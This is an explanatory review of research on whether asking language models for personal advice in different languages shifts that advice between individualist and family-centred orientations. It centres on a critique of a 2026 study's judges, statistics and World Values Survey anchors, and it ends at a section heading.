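# How the language of a question changes the personal advice language models give

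## What it means for a question's language to signal culture

People ask AI assistants about marriage, parents, work and health in dozens of languages. These assistants run on language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever a user writes. The same model usually serves all the languages, and its advice on a personal matter can lean towards what the user wants or what the family needs. Researchers have begun to test whether changing only the language of the question shifts the advice from one towards the other.

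Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave three models a dilemma about an eldest child who has been offered a very good job abroad. The parents are ageing and need regular help, the younger siblings can't manage alone, and the relatives say the duty falls on the eldest. The parents insist they will be fine, though they are plainly struggling. An individualist answer treats the decision as the eldest child's own. It would recommend taking the job, if that is what they want, and then handling the parents' needs as a practical problem, for example by hiring a carer, sending money and flying home twice a year. An interdependent answer starts from the family. It would recommend talking to the parents and siblings before accepting anything, and staying, or at least putting off the move, unless the family can find an arrangement that works for the parents.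 Most real answers mix the two, so they usually differ in how far they let the parents' needs limit the choice.

### Two orientations, and whose they are

The distinction comes from a cultural psychology paper, *Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991), which described two ways people understand themselves, called construals of the self. Someone with an independent construal understands their behaviour mainly through their own thoughts, feelings and abilities. Someone with an interdependent construal sees themselves as part of a set of relationships and organises their behaviour around what others in those relationships think, feel and do. They have opinions and ambitions too, but these come second, and keeping them in check for the sake of the relationship is part of being mature.

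Geert Hofstede's *Culture's Consequences* (1980) compared countries on a scale from collectivism to individualism. These terms overlap enough with "interdependent" and "independent" that researchers on language models mostly use the two pairs interchangeably. In advice, an individualist (or independent) orientation puts personal goals, choice and wellbeing first, while a collectivist (or interdependent) one puts family, group duties and harmony first.

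Markus and Kitayama called both general tendencies that may emerge when one considers the members of a culture as a whole, and they expected individuals to vary a good deal. They suspected that the standard American picture fit White, middle-class men of Western European descent best, and women and other ethnic groups less well. Their interdependent category was also broad, covering Japan, other Asian cultures, Africa, Latin America and much of southern Europe.

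A language is an indirect sign of culture because societies with different values can share it. English is the official language of Nigeria and the main language of the United States, but the survey data that Jeripity Venkata used put Nigeria near the collectivist end of a five-point scale and the United States on the individualist side of the middle. Spanish is spoken in both Madrid and rural Guatemala. Spanish grammar doesn't encode family-mindedness, so if a model gives more family-minded advice in Spanish, the language is at most a clue to who is probably asking.

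### Language as a cue, in people and in models

The language of a question gives some evidence of the writer's cultural background. Someone who writes in Hindi very likely grew up in India or in an Indian family, and a thoughtful human adviser would bear that in mind.

Language can also influence people less deliberately, through what psychologists call priming. One experience brings related ideas to mind, and those ideas then affect what a person does next. A bilingual who speaks Chinese with their parents and English at university has picked up different habits with each language, and hearing one language may bring out the habits that go with it. *Cultural Experience Influences Multisensory Emotion Perception in Bilinguals* cites an experiment in which Greek-English bilinguals felt concern for a story's protagonist when they heard the story in Greek and indifference when they heard it in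 English.

Training could lead a language model to associate a language with a culture. Chinese text comes mostly from people in Chinese-speaking societies, so a model that has learned what tends to follow a Chinese question about parents may have learned the advice those people give. Alternatively, it may have learned most of what it knows about giving advice from English and apply that in other languages too. A model's English default is the orientation it shows in English with no cultural cue, which it may keep in other languages.

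Experiments on people are a useful guide to how big an effect to expect. In *Language and the Bicultural Self* (2002), Ross, Xun and Wilson randomly assigned 52 Chinese-born people in Canada, most of them from Hong Kong, to answer questions in English or Chinese. Those who answered in English described themselves in more independent terms and agreed less with traditional Chinese views. In *Language and Self-Construal Priming* (2004), Kemmelmeier and Cheng ran a similar experiment with 126 students in Hong Kong, using a standard questionnaire with separate scores for independence and interdependence instead of open self-descriptions. Answering in English raised the independence scores but didn't change the interdependence scores. This fits Kemmelmeier and Cheng's prediction that a language mainly brings out the side of a person that their surroundings don't already bring out. They also predicted,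 and found, a stronger effect in women.

Comparing results from such different questionnaires takes a common unit. The usual one is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

d = (average in English − average in Chinese) / standard deviation

Suppose bilinguals rate their own independence on a seven-point scale and average 5.0 in English and 4.8 in Chinese, with individual ratings typically about 1 point from the average. Then d is 0.2 / 1, or 0.2. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. At 0.2, the two groups overlap almost entirely. If one person is chosen at random from each group, the one who answered in English will have the higher score only about 56% of the time.

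Oyserman and Lee (2008), in *Does Culture Influence What and How We Think?*, used this unit to pool 67 experiments, with 6,240 participants, that had primed individualism and collectivism in one way or another. The average effect was 0.34. Asking people to spend two minutes thinking about what they share with their family and friends, or about what sets them apart, did rather better, at 0.49. Language did worst of all. Across ten studies its average effect was 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.21, so the true average could be zero. Five of the ten looked at how people described themselves, and their results are all over the place (a positive d means more independent answers in English):

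| Who answered | Languages | People | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong college and high school students | English, Chinese | 152 | 0.70 |
| Chinese-born people in Canada (Ross, Xun and Wilson) | English, Chinese | 52 | 0.46 |
| Hong Kong college and middle school students (Kemmelmeier and Cheng) | English, Chinese | 126 | 0.21 |
| Filipino high school students | English, Cebuano | 166 | −0.04 |
| Nepali adults | English, Nepali | 171 | −0.27 |

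Two of the other studies pulled the overall average down. Both took place in Hong Kong under British rule, with a foreign experimenter, and in both the participants answered in a more Chinese way when the questionnaire was in English. Oyserman and Lee suspect that English stood for colonial power in that setting. Without those two studies, the average rises to 0.23. Excluding them is reasonable to try, but doing so for this reason means accepting that what a language cues depends on its meaning to the people using it. For values, which are closer to advice than self-descriptions are, the four language studies average 0.01.

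Later results are mixed. *The effects of language priming on independent and interdependent self-construal* found that mainland Chinese students who were still learning English scored lower on independence in English, the reverse of the Hong Kong result. Researchers have also had trouble replicating priming with cues other than language. In *Are Hong Kongese Still Bicultural?*, Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales (2025) ran six preregistered experiments (they fixed their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data) with 2,671 people in total. They showed participants pictures of Chinese or Western icons, then asked why one fish was swimming ahead of the others. In the original 1997 experiment, American pictures had made people more likely to say that the fish was leading the group, with an effect size (d) of 0.38. Across the six replications, the effect size was 0.04 in the opposite direction.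 Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales think Hong Kong has probably changed, rather than that the original result was a fluke, though they admit that this is speculation. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* supports cultural priming on the mainland, again with cultural symbols as the cue.

Wu (2021), in *Self-construal priming does not shift self-descriptions, value endorsement, or social obligation judgment*, failed to replicate another classic study in the field. Yang and Vignoles (2023) compared two standard priming tasks in British and Chinese participants and found that they activated different mixtures of independence and interdependence, which makes an average over such tasks hard to interpret. Oyserman and Lee themselves estimated that the overall effect of 0.34 could be twice its true size because of missing studies, such as unpublished null results. Correcting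 for these reduced it to 0.17.

None of these failed replications used language as the prime, so they don't refute Ross, Xun and Wilson, but they make it unwise to rely on a study of 52 people. Switching language probably shifts some bilinguals' responses a little, and occasionally in the opposite direction from the one expected. If a model's advice changed a great deal between English and Chinese, it would be changing more than the average bilingual person does.

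### Four things a study can vary

Models are easier to experiment on than people because the same model can answer a question in two languages, each time in a new conversation with no memory of the other version. The difficulty is deciding what to change between the versions, for example when the question says the eldest child lives in Delhi.

- The prompt language is the language of the question itself. The experimenter translates the dilemma into Hindi.
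- A country label states the user's origin outright. The question can stay in English, with "I am from India" added to it.
- A persona prompt tells the model who to be. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* gives the example of asking a model, in English, to "assume the role of a Chinese person".
- The reply language is the language the model answers in. It normally follows the prompt language, but an experimenter can ask in Hindi and request the answer in English.

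Studies that combine these signals are hard to interpret. A persona prompt differs from the others because it has the model speak as a member of a culture instead of advising one. A big shift under a persona prompt is evidence that the model can imitate Chinese views when told to, but not that it offers them unasked to a user who writes in Chinese.

Prompt language and country label are easy to confuse because a question in Hindi with no label still hints strongly at where the user lives. Comparing it with an unlabelled English question therefore mixes the effect of the language with the effect of a guess about nationality. A cleaner comparison keeps "I am from India" in both versions and changes only the language around it. Strictly, the language effect is the change in an answer caused by prompt language when the question and any country label stay the same. Jeripity Venkata's design allows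 this comparison, but it doesn't vary the reply language separately, so it can't show whether an answer changes because the question is in Hindi or because the reply is.

It is also hard to translate a question without changing it. Jeripity Venkata used machine translation, and warns that "family obligation" has connotations in Hindi that a direct translation doesn't fully preserve. Some of what looks like a language effect may therefore come from asking a slightly different question.

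### Turning advice into numbers

The simplest method replaces free text with ratings and forced choices, which need no interpretation. Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang, whose work MIT Sloan describes, had models rate statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and choose between pairs of circles, where more overlap stood for a closer tie to relatives or colleagues. They also asked which of two insurance slogans a company should use, one about "your future" and the other about "your family's future". But it is fairly obvious what a questionnaire about values measures, and Jeripity Venkata objects that a model can produce the culturally fitting rating and then give quite different advice when a user brings an actual problem.

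Open answers avoid that objection, but they have to be turned into numbers some other way, such as by counting words or themes. *Hablo Inglés y Español* used text analysis on the self-descriptions of Mexican-American bilinguals. The themes specific to English included college, daily difficulties and sociability, while those specific to Spanish were relationships, hobbies and a wish to keep the peace. Counts are easy to produce and anyone can repeat them, but they aren't always comparable across languages. Spanish and Chinese speakers often drop the subject pronoun, so a count of "I" can fall without any change in outlook.

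The other way is to use a model judge, a second language model that reads each answer and scores it. Jeripity Venkata's judges used a scale from 1 (strongly collectivist) through 3 (balanced) to 5 (strongly individualist). Unlike a word count, a judge can distinguish an answer that includes "talk to your parents first" as a courtesy from one that makes it the main advice. But the judge may also be biased, having learned from much the same text as the model under test. Jeripity Venkata's instructions to the judge also included the user's country, so identical advice could in principle score differently for a Nigerian and a German. Human raters who speak the language would be a good check on the judge's scores.

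Cohen's d can also mislead here because it divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores. People differ a lot from one another, but a model's answers to one question may hardly differ. If a judge gives the English answers an average of 4.0 and the Hindi answers 3.9, and the standard deviation is 0.1, then d is 1.0, which is conventionally a large effect, even though no user would notice the difference. The raw difference is therefore worth reading alongside d.

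### Three ways it could turn out

Suppose the English answers to the eldest child average 4.0 on the judge's scale, and the typical Hindi speaker scores 3.0 on a comparable scale in a survey. If the Hindi answers also average about 4.0, the English default has persisted. If they average 3.4, the advice has moved 60% of the way towards the speakers' norms.

The third possibility is a shift that doesn't match those norms. The Hindi answers might average 4.4, further from the speakers' average than the English answers were. Or they might average 2.0, which is a shift in the right direction but ends up as far below the speakers' average as the English answers were above it. That looks more like a stereotype of an Indian family than knowledge of one. Someone who compared only the Hindi and English answers would count 2.0 as a bigger success than 3.4. Telling these cases apart requires outside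 evidence of what speakers believe. The usual source is the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey whose seventh wave ran mainly from 2017 to 2022. It samples people by country rather than by language.

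## Ten family and work dilemmas asked in English and eight other languages

Jeripity Venkata's April 2026 study put realistic requests for advice to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Imaginary users in Brazil, China, Germany, India, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, Russia, South Korea and the United States all asked about the same ten dilemmas.

### The dilemmas

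In one dilemma, the writer is in the second year of a degree that their parents chose and paid for with savings and loans. They hate it, are failing, and have been working seriously on something else for years. The parents say dropping out would devastate them and humiliate the family. In another, the writer's family has found them an educated, financially stable marriage partner from a good family and has already started making plans, but the writer feels no connection when the two meet. The relatives answer that feelings grow after commitment. In a third, an employee is certain that a manager's decision will do harm, but their workplace treats openly objecting to a senior as disrespect.

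The dilemma of the eldest child with the job offer abroad is also one of the ten. The other six involve a wife whose husband wants her to give up her career, an unhappy couple with young children, a family that opposes therapy, a work event that clashes with a religious one, a doctor who dismisses a patient's doubts, and a relative who is secretly harming people outside the family. Every dilemma ends with "What should I do?"

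In most of the dilemmas, the writer already leans towards one choice. The student feels "suffocated", the wife doesn't want to give up her career, and the person with anxiety feels they need help. An adviser from almost anywhere might favour what the writer wants. In a few cases, there are also good reasons for the supposedly individualist answer that have little to do with individualism. A doctor has already recommended the therapy, and reporting the relative would protect other people.

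High scores on these dilemmas are therefore weak evidence of an individualist outlook. This matters less for comparing languages, because the slant is much the same in all of them. But the slant does leave little room for higher scores, since the unlabelled English answers already averaged 4.23 out of 5. Another language could lower that average much more than it could raise it.

### Four versions of each question

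Jeripity Venkata used Google Translate to put the dilemmas into Hindi, Mandarin Chinese, Russian, Portuguese, Korean, Spanish, German and Japanese. The American and Nigerian users wrote in English. The paper's abstract mentions seven languages, but its appendix lists nine, including English. The study didn't test advice in Arabic.

For an Indian user, the four possible versions of a question are:

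- English with no country label.
- Hindi with no country label.
- Hindi with the sentence "I am from India" just before the final question.
- English with "I am from India" in the same place.

The study ran the unlabelled English version for the American user as a baseline, and the other three versions for each of the nine remaining countries. That makes 28 combinations of country and version, or 840 answers across ten dilemmas and three models.

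The language effect is the difference between the answers to the last two versions, labelled Hindi and labelled English. Comparing answers to the two unlabelled versions isolates the effect of language less well but is closer to ordinary use, since people seldom state their nationality when asking for advice.

### How the judges scored the answers

Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, acted as judges. Each was told to act as a cultural values researcher, given the user's country, and asked for four scores from 1 to 5. The main score, which combines both judges' ratings, measures individualism against collectivism. The other three measure autonomy, authority and family.

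These instructions include the answer but not the dilemma, so the judge has to infer from the advice what the user asked. They explain the scale only with short labels for 1, 3 and 5. The judge also has to give a one-sentence reason, but only after the four scores. Because a language model writes its output in order, that reason can't improve the scores. Asking for explanations does seem to help, though. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that GPT-4o graded the same content more consistently across languages when it also had to justify its grade, and their published template puts the justification first.

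The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.575, so about a third of the variation in one judge's scores is shared with the other's (0.575² ≈ 0.33). The judges agree well enough to be measuring something in common, but a different pair could easily have produced somewhat different averages.

Llama scored almost everything close to 3 on the three additional measures, so the paper reports only DeepSeek-V3's scores. The autonomy scores are near the top of the scale, at 4.64 for GPT-5.4, 4.62 for Claude and 4.37 for Gemini. Authority averages 3.15, close to neutral. The family average of 2.77 can't show which way the advice leans, because it is unclear which way DeepSeek-V3 applied the scale. The paper takes the score to mean that the models play down family obligations, but the instructions define low numbers as collectivist, and a judge that followed them literally would give 2.77 to advice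 leaning slightly towards the family.

### Claude and Gemini moved in opposite directions

On the main score, Claude and GPT-5.4 were almost equally individualist overall (d = 0.017), and Gemini scored about 0.32 standard deviations lower than both. The models responded to language quite differently. In the table, a minus sign means the advice became more collectivist. The first two columns of numbers compare the user's own language with English when both versions state the country. The last two compare answers for the nine other countries with the American baseline, in units of Cohen's d.

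| Model | Own language against English, both labelled (points) | p-value | Own language, no label, against US baseline (d) | English with label against US baseline (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.144 | 0.017 | −0.39 | −0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.139 | 0.034 | −0.75 | −1.21 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.094 | 0.097 | −0.32 | −0.61 |

These language effects are small. Each model answered about 90 pairs of labelled questions, with one question in each pair in the user's own language and the other in English. Claude's −0.144 is equivalent to both judges marking 13 of the 90 answers one point lower and the rest the same.

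These results are also statistically weak. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if language had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Testing three models gives three chances of a fluke, so a standard correction divides the threshold by three, to 0.0167. Claude's p-value is just above that, and the other two are well above it. The same ten dilemmas also recur in every country, so the 90 pairs provide less evidence than 90 unrelated questions would.

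Jeripity Venkata concludes that Claude becomes more collectivist in the user's language, that Gemini becomes more individualist, and that GPT-5.4 is "language-agnostic". The last description is hard to defend. GPT-5.4 shifted in the same direction as Gemini and two-thirds as far, a difference of only 0.045 points. Gemini's p-value fell below 0.05 and GPT-5.4's didn't, but that doesn't show that the two models differ.

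The difference between Claude and Gemini is better supported than either model's effect alone. The p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.06 for each model's effect. The two effects differ by 0.283 points, with a standard error of about 0.09, so the difference is around three times its standard error. This comparison calls for some caution because it was made after the results were known.

Gemini moved towards individualism only in the comparison where the user had stated a country. When the user stated no country, Gemini's answers in the user's own language were clearly more collectivist than the American baseline (d = −0.75, 95% confidence interval −1.42 to −0.18), though less collectivist than its answers to English questions that stated a country. A Korean user who writes to Gemini in Korean without stating a nationality shouldn't expect more individualist advice than an American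 gets in English.

For Claude and GPT-5.4, the confidence intervals for the unlabelled comparison include zero, which is unsurprising with a baseline of only ten answers per model. In all three models, answers to the labelled English question were further from the baseline than answers to the unlabelled question in the user's own language.

### Language by language

The scores below are averaged over the three models for each language, and each comes from about thirty answers. The last column is the labelled score in the user's own language minus the labelled English score, which measures the effect of language once the country is known.

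| Language (user's country) | Own language, no label | Own language, with label | English, with label | What language adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi (India) | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 | −0.12 |
| Chinese (China) | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 0.00 |
| Spanish (Mexico) | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 | +0.02 |
| Russian (Russia) | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 | +0.15 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 | +0.25 |
| Korean (South Korea) | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 | +0.10 |
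| Japanese (Japan) | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 | +0.13 |
| German (Germany) | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 | −0.25 |
| English (Nigeria) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 | −0.01 |
| Average | 3.94 | 3.74 | 3.71 | +0.03 |

Questions in Hindi get the most collectivist advice by a wide margin, but once users say they are from India, asking in Hindi instead of English lowers the score by only 0.12. For users who say they are from China or Mexico, the language makes essentially no difference. Stating the country has a much larger effect. When the question is in English, scores are 1.18 points below the American baseline for users who say they are from India, and 0.73 below it for those who say they are from China or Mexico.

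The average in the bottom row looks like evidence that language hardly matters, at 3.74 against 3.71. But it is also the average of three model effects that partly cancel:

(−0.144 + 0.139 + 0.094) / 3 = +0.030

A user talks to one model at a time, so the average understates how much changing the language alters the advice any one person gets. Each row has the same problem. The Chinese row is exactly zero, which could mean that no model changed its advice between Chinese and English, or that Claude's answers moved one way and Gemini's the other.

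The variation between languages isn't strong evidence either. With thirty pairs per language, the standard error is about 0.1, assuming the pairs are as noisy as in the results for each model. Only the German and Portuguese differences are large relative to that error, and neither would remain significant after correcting for testing eight languages. If they are real, they don't fit a simple account in which a language brings out the values of its speakers. The German answers were less individualist than the English answers to someone who said they were German, and Portuguese made the advice to Brazilians more individualist.

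#### What a language tells the model without a label

The first column of scores applies to users who don't mention where they are from. Writing in Hindi without a label lowers the average from the 4.23 baseline to 3.15, a drop of 1.08 points. Writing in English and stating that one is from India lowers it by 1.18 points, so Hindi alone produces about 92% of the shift that the label produces. The share is 38% for Chinese (0.28 of 0.73) and 25% for Spanish (0.18 of 0.73).

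Some languages reveal the user's country better than others, which could explain the result for Spanish but not for Japanese. A question in Spanish could come from any of twenty countries, many of them unlike Mexico. Almost everyone who writes to an assistant in fluent Japanese is Japanese, yet the language alone produces only 45% of the label's shift. Adding "I am from Japan" to a question already in Japanese lowers the score by a further 0.27.

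People don't normally mention something that obvious unless they think it matters. A model may therefore treat the label as both information and a hint that the user wants advice suited to Japan. If so, the labelled versions exaggerate how much culture affects everyday advice, and the unlabelled ones are the better guide. In the unlabelled versions, the averages for Chinese, Spanish, Russian, Portuguese, Korean, Japanese and German, but not Hindi, all lie between 3.90 and 4.10, not far below the American 4.23.

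### Did the judges react to the user's country?

Information about the user's country could bias a judge in either direction. A judge that associates India with family duty might score advice to an Indian user as more collectivist than it is, or it might rate ordinary advice as strikingly individualist because the user is Indian.

Telling a model where an author comes from can change how it judges a statement. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social and political topics, and varied what they told the models about the author. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, by 6.18 percentage points compared with no attribution. DeepSeek Reasoner comes from the same company as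 one of Jeripity Venkata's judges.

In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwanese sovereignty at 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as Chinese, on the grounds that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Most topics produced much smaller effects, and rating agreement with an author is a different task from scoring advice to a user. But the example shows a model judging the same text differently because of what it expected someone of the author's nationality to believe.

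The comparison between labelled Hindi and labelled English largely avoids this problem, because the judge's instructions mention India both times. The comparisons with the American baseline are still affected, because the judges scored the baseline answers as advice to an American and the Hindi ones as advice to an Indian. The models had no way to tailor the baseline answers to Americans, since an unlabelled English question is the same text whoever sends it.

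Nigeria provides a check on whether the country named in the judges' instructions affects the scores. The Nigerian user's own language in the study is English, so the unlabelled Nigerian questions are identical to the American ones, and only the country in the judges' instructions differs. The answers averaged 4.17 when the judges scored them as advice to a Nigerian and 4.23 when they scored them as advice to an American. Lowering the scores of two out of every 30 answers by one point would produce about the same gap.

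This is somewhat reassuring, but the test covered only one pair of countries, and the judges may have stronger preconceptions about India than about Nigeria. Still, those preconceptions could explain the whole gap between Hindi and the baseline only if naming India moved the judges' scores about eighteen times as much as naming Nigeria did.

The Nigerian questions also confirm that the label changes the advice itself. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the average from 4.17 to 3.78, while the language and the country in the judges' instructions stayed the same. For Nigeria, "own language with label" and "English with label" are identical, so the study in effect ran that version twice. (The paper's limitations section lists a different pair of versions as identical, which must be a slip, since those two differ by the label.) The two averages, 3.77 and 3.78, show that the results are stable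 when nothing changes, but they don't rule out other kinds of error, such as an unlucky choice of dilemmas.

### Did they react to the language of the answer?

The judges probably read one version in Hindi and the other in English, which is a more serious problem for the language effect. If a judge scores Hindi text differently from English text with the same meaning, the study would record a language effect even if the advice were identical.

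In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested model judges on the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional human translations. The judges rated answer quality from 1 to 5, and the average rating differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. The pattern persisted in stronger models, including GPT-4.1-mini, with a range of about 0.6 points.

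These differences are larger than any in the last column of the language table. Zhou and colleagues measured quality ratings, and ratings of individualism may not shift in the same direction or by the same amount. But a language effect of 0.12 is hard to rely on when just translating an answer can change a judge's quality score by several times as much.

Llama 3.3 70B looks like a particularly risky judge here. Fu and Liu tested it and four other judges on parallel texts, measuring consistency across languages with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When Llama graded answers from 1 to 5, its kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.21 depending on the task, even though all the answers were reference answers that should have received a 5 in every language.

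Using two judges helps somewhat but doesn't guarantee that their errors cancel. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, collected over a million scores from four judges in 27 languages. When they translated the judging instructions from English into the language of the text, the average score Gemma 3 gave the same material rose by 0.83, while Aya Expanse's fell by 0.32. Jeripity Venkata's judges worked from English instructions throughout, and it is unknown whether translated instructions would have raised or lowered their scores.

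If the judges scored every non-English answer higher or lower by the same fixed amount, all three models' language effects would shift equally. That bias couldn't explain why Claude's effect is negative and Gemini's is positive, and the gap of 0.283 points between them would stay the same. But it would be unclear which model's advice had changed. If the bias were +0.14, Gemini's advice wouldn't really have changed and Claude's would have moved by about −0.28. A bias of −0.14 would instead mean that Claude's advice hadn't really changed.

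Settling this would take fairly little work. Jeripity Venkata has published all 840 answers with the judges' scores, so another researcher could translate the non-English replies into English and score them again, this time without telling the judge the user's country. Ratings from native speakers, which the paper recommends, would be better still. The paper raises the concern that the judges share the individualist leanings of the models they score and so inflate the scores. The bias could just as well work the other way, since a judge with individualist leanings might mistake individualist advice for balanced advice and give it a 3.

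### Translation and politeness

Errors in the machine translation don't average out across the models, because all three received the same translated question. One bad translation affects a tenth of the answers in that language. If it moved each of those answers by a point, the language's average would change by 0.1, about the size of most of the language effects in the table. Jeripity Venkata claims only that each translation presents the same dilemma with the same explicit obligation, and leaves checks by professional translators to future work. A distorted question, like a fixed bias in the judges, doesn't easily explain why Claude and Gemini moved in opposite directions.

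A judge might also mistake respectful grammar for respect for family authority, and give an answer in Hindi or Korean a more collectivist score than the same advice would get in English. Hindi pronouns and verbs mark levels of respect, as *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) describes, so it is hard to mention someone's father in Hindi without indicating how much respect to show him. Korean verb endings similarly reflect the speaker's relationship to the hearer, and *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) lists six speech styles that they mark.

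Jeripity Venkata considers this possibility and replies that English questions with a country label also drew much more collectivist advice, though English grammar has no such respectful forms. This defends the label effect well, but not the language effect, where only one of the two answers uses those forms.

The table provides better evidence against the idea that respectful grammar drives the scores. If it did, Korean and Japanese answers should look more collectivist than English answers to the same users, but they look slightly more individualist, by 0.10 and 0.13. Hindi answers do look more collectivist, by 0.12, but German answers shift twice as far, although German's grammar of respect is much simpler.

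## How advice in each language compares with what people there say in surveys

Asking in Hindi lowers the advice score for users in India by 0.12, a small shift towards the family. Jeripity Venkata tried to determine whether this shift brings the advice closer to what Indians believe by comparing every piece of advice with the World Values Survey.

The method matches each dilemma to one survey question. It takes a country's average answer to that question and converts it to the judges' five-point scale:

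anchor = 1 + 4 × (country average − lowest possible answer) / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

If survey answers run from 1 to 4 and a country averages 2.5, its anchor is 3. The gap is the judges' score minus the anchor. India's anchor for the eldest-child dilemma is 2.56, so advice that scores 3.5 has a gap of +0.94, which means it is more individualist than the survey figure.

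### The published gaps

The gap between the advice and local survey answers averages +0.76 over all 840 answers. It is +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. The gap is widest for the wife's career (+1.85), the arranged marriage (about +1.8) and the unhappy marriage (+1.44). For the employee who disagrees with a manager, the gap is −0.26, so the advice looks more deferential than local opinion.

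Jeripity Venkata reports that the gap is largest for Nigeria (+1.85) and India (+0.82), the countries furthest from Western individualism, and that only Japan's is negative (−0.43). But the paper's tables give a different ranking. The figures below are each country's advice scores and anchors, averaged over the ten dilemmas. The resulting gaps are within 0.02 of those the paper states.

| Country | Advice | Survey anchor | Gap |
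|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.70 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

India comes fifth, behind Russia, China and Brazil. The American result is also odd, because the models' advice to Americans scores 0.65 above the American anchor, only a little less than the average gap overall. If the models simply had American values, their advice should be close to that anchor. The models may be more individualist than Americans are, or a 4 from the judges may not mean the same thing as a 4 from the survey.

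### The survey questions are about other things

A more basic problem is that four of the five World Values Survey questions behind the anchors aren't about the topics the paper names, according to the survey's official Wave 7 questionnaire.

| Item | Topic in the paper | What the questionnaire asks | Dilemmas it anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in your life | Therapy; religious event |
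| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women | Eldest child; harmful relative |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad | Arranged marriage; unhappy marriage |
| Q71 | Authority | How much confidence you have in the government | Student; manager; doctor |
| Q75 | Gender roles | How much confidence you have in universities | Wife's career |

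The anchors suggest that the paper used data from the wrong survey items, rather than merely misprinting the item numbers. On "authority", China has the lowest possible anchor and Mexico the highest. That fits confidence in the government, since people in China report a great deal of it and people in Mexico very little. On the paper's reading, the same figures would mean that Mexicans are readier than Americans or Germans to defy their parents, managers and doctors. The anchors would also make Germany (2.09) more traditional on "gender roles" than Russia (2.75) or Japan (3.10), and Americans (2.10) less accepting of "divorce" than Indians (2.39).

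The largest gap in the study, +1.85 on the wife's career, is the difference between advice about a woman's job and public confidence in universities, so it doesn't measure how far the advice is from local views of working wives. The gaps for Nigeria and India and the overall gap of +0.76 are invalid for the same reason. These numbers aren't evidence that the models are more individualist than most of their users, though that may well be true.

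Only one dilemma, the clash between a religious event and a work event, has a clearly relevant survey question. The average gap there is −0.04, but one dilemma is too little evidence to support the opposite conclusion.

Jeripity Venkata checked the matching by having GPT-4o assign each dilemma to one of the same five variables. The two sets of assignments agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.62). But the paper describes the disagreements in terms of topics such as obedience and divorce. GPT-4o could also assign a dilemma about an unhappy marriage to "divorce" without anyone noticing that Q45 isn't about divorce.

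### Country averages that hit the limit

Seven of the fifty anchors are exactly 1.00 or 5.00. According to a note in the paper, these countries' averages fall at the lowest or highest possible answer. For Mexico on Q71, that would require every respondent to have no confidence at all in the government. In the World Values Survey (2024) data for Mexico, 54% gave that answer and 17% had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence. Excluding the few who didn't answer, the Mexican average is 3.32 on the four-point scale, or 4.10 after applying the stated formula.

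Three other anchors fail the same check against the counts in the World Values Survey files for the United States (2024), China (2023) and Japan (2023).

| Country and item | Anchor in the paper | Anchor from the stated formula |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico, Q71 | 5.00 | 4.10 |
| United States, Q71 | 4.10 | 3.56 |
| China, Q75 | 1.59 | 2.07 |
| Japan, Q45 | 5.00 | 4.59 |

Most likely, the calculation rescaled each item using the lowest and highest country averages in some group of countries, instead of the lowest and highest possible answers. On Q71, that would make Mexico's 3.32 the top of the scale. For the American average of 2.92 to become 4.10, China, the country at the bottom, would have to average about 1.55. That is between "a great deal" and "quite a lot" of confidence, which is quite believable.

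An anchor of 5.00 would then mean only that no other country in the group scored higher, whereas a judge's 5 means that the advice is strongly individualist. Subtracting one from the other mixes a relative scale with an absolute one. Adding a more extreme country to the group would change the other countries' anchors, and therefore their gaps, even if their survey answers stayed the same.

The paper also gives two anchors for India on Q75, 2.08 in the text and 1.00 in the table. An answer scoring 3.9 would therefore have a gap of +1.82 or +2.90, depending on the anchor. The 2.08 is India's average over all five items, and the published gap for India fits the table. The origin of the Indian data is also unclear. The paper cites a 2022 release of Wave 7, but according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*, India's data date from 2023 and were added to Wave 7 in an April 2024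 update.

### What is left of the Japan result

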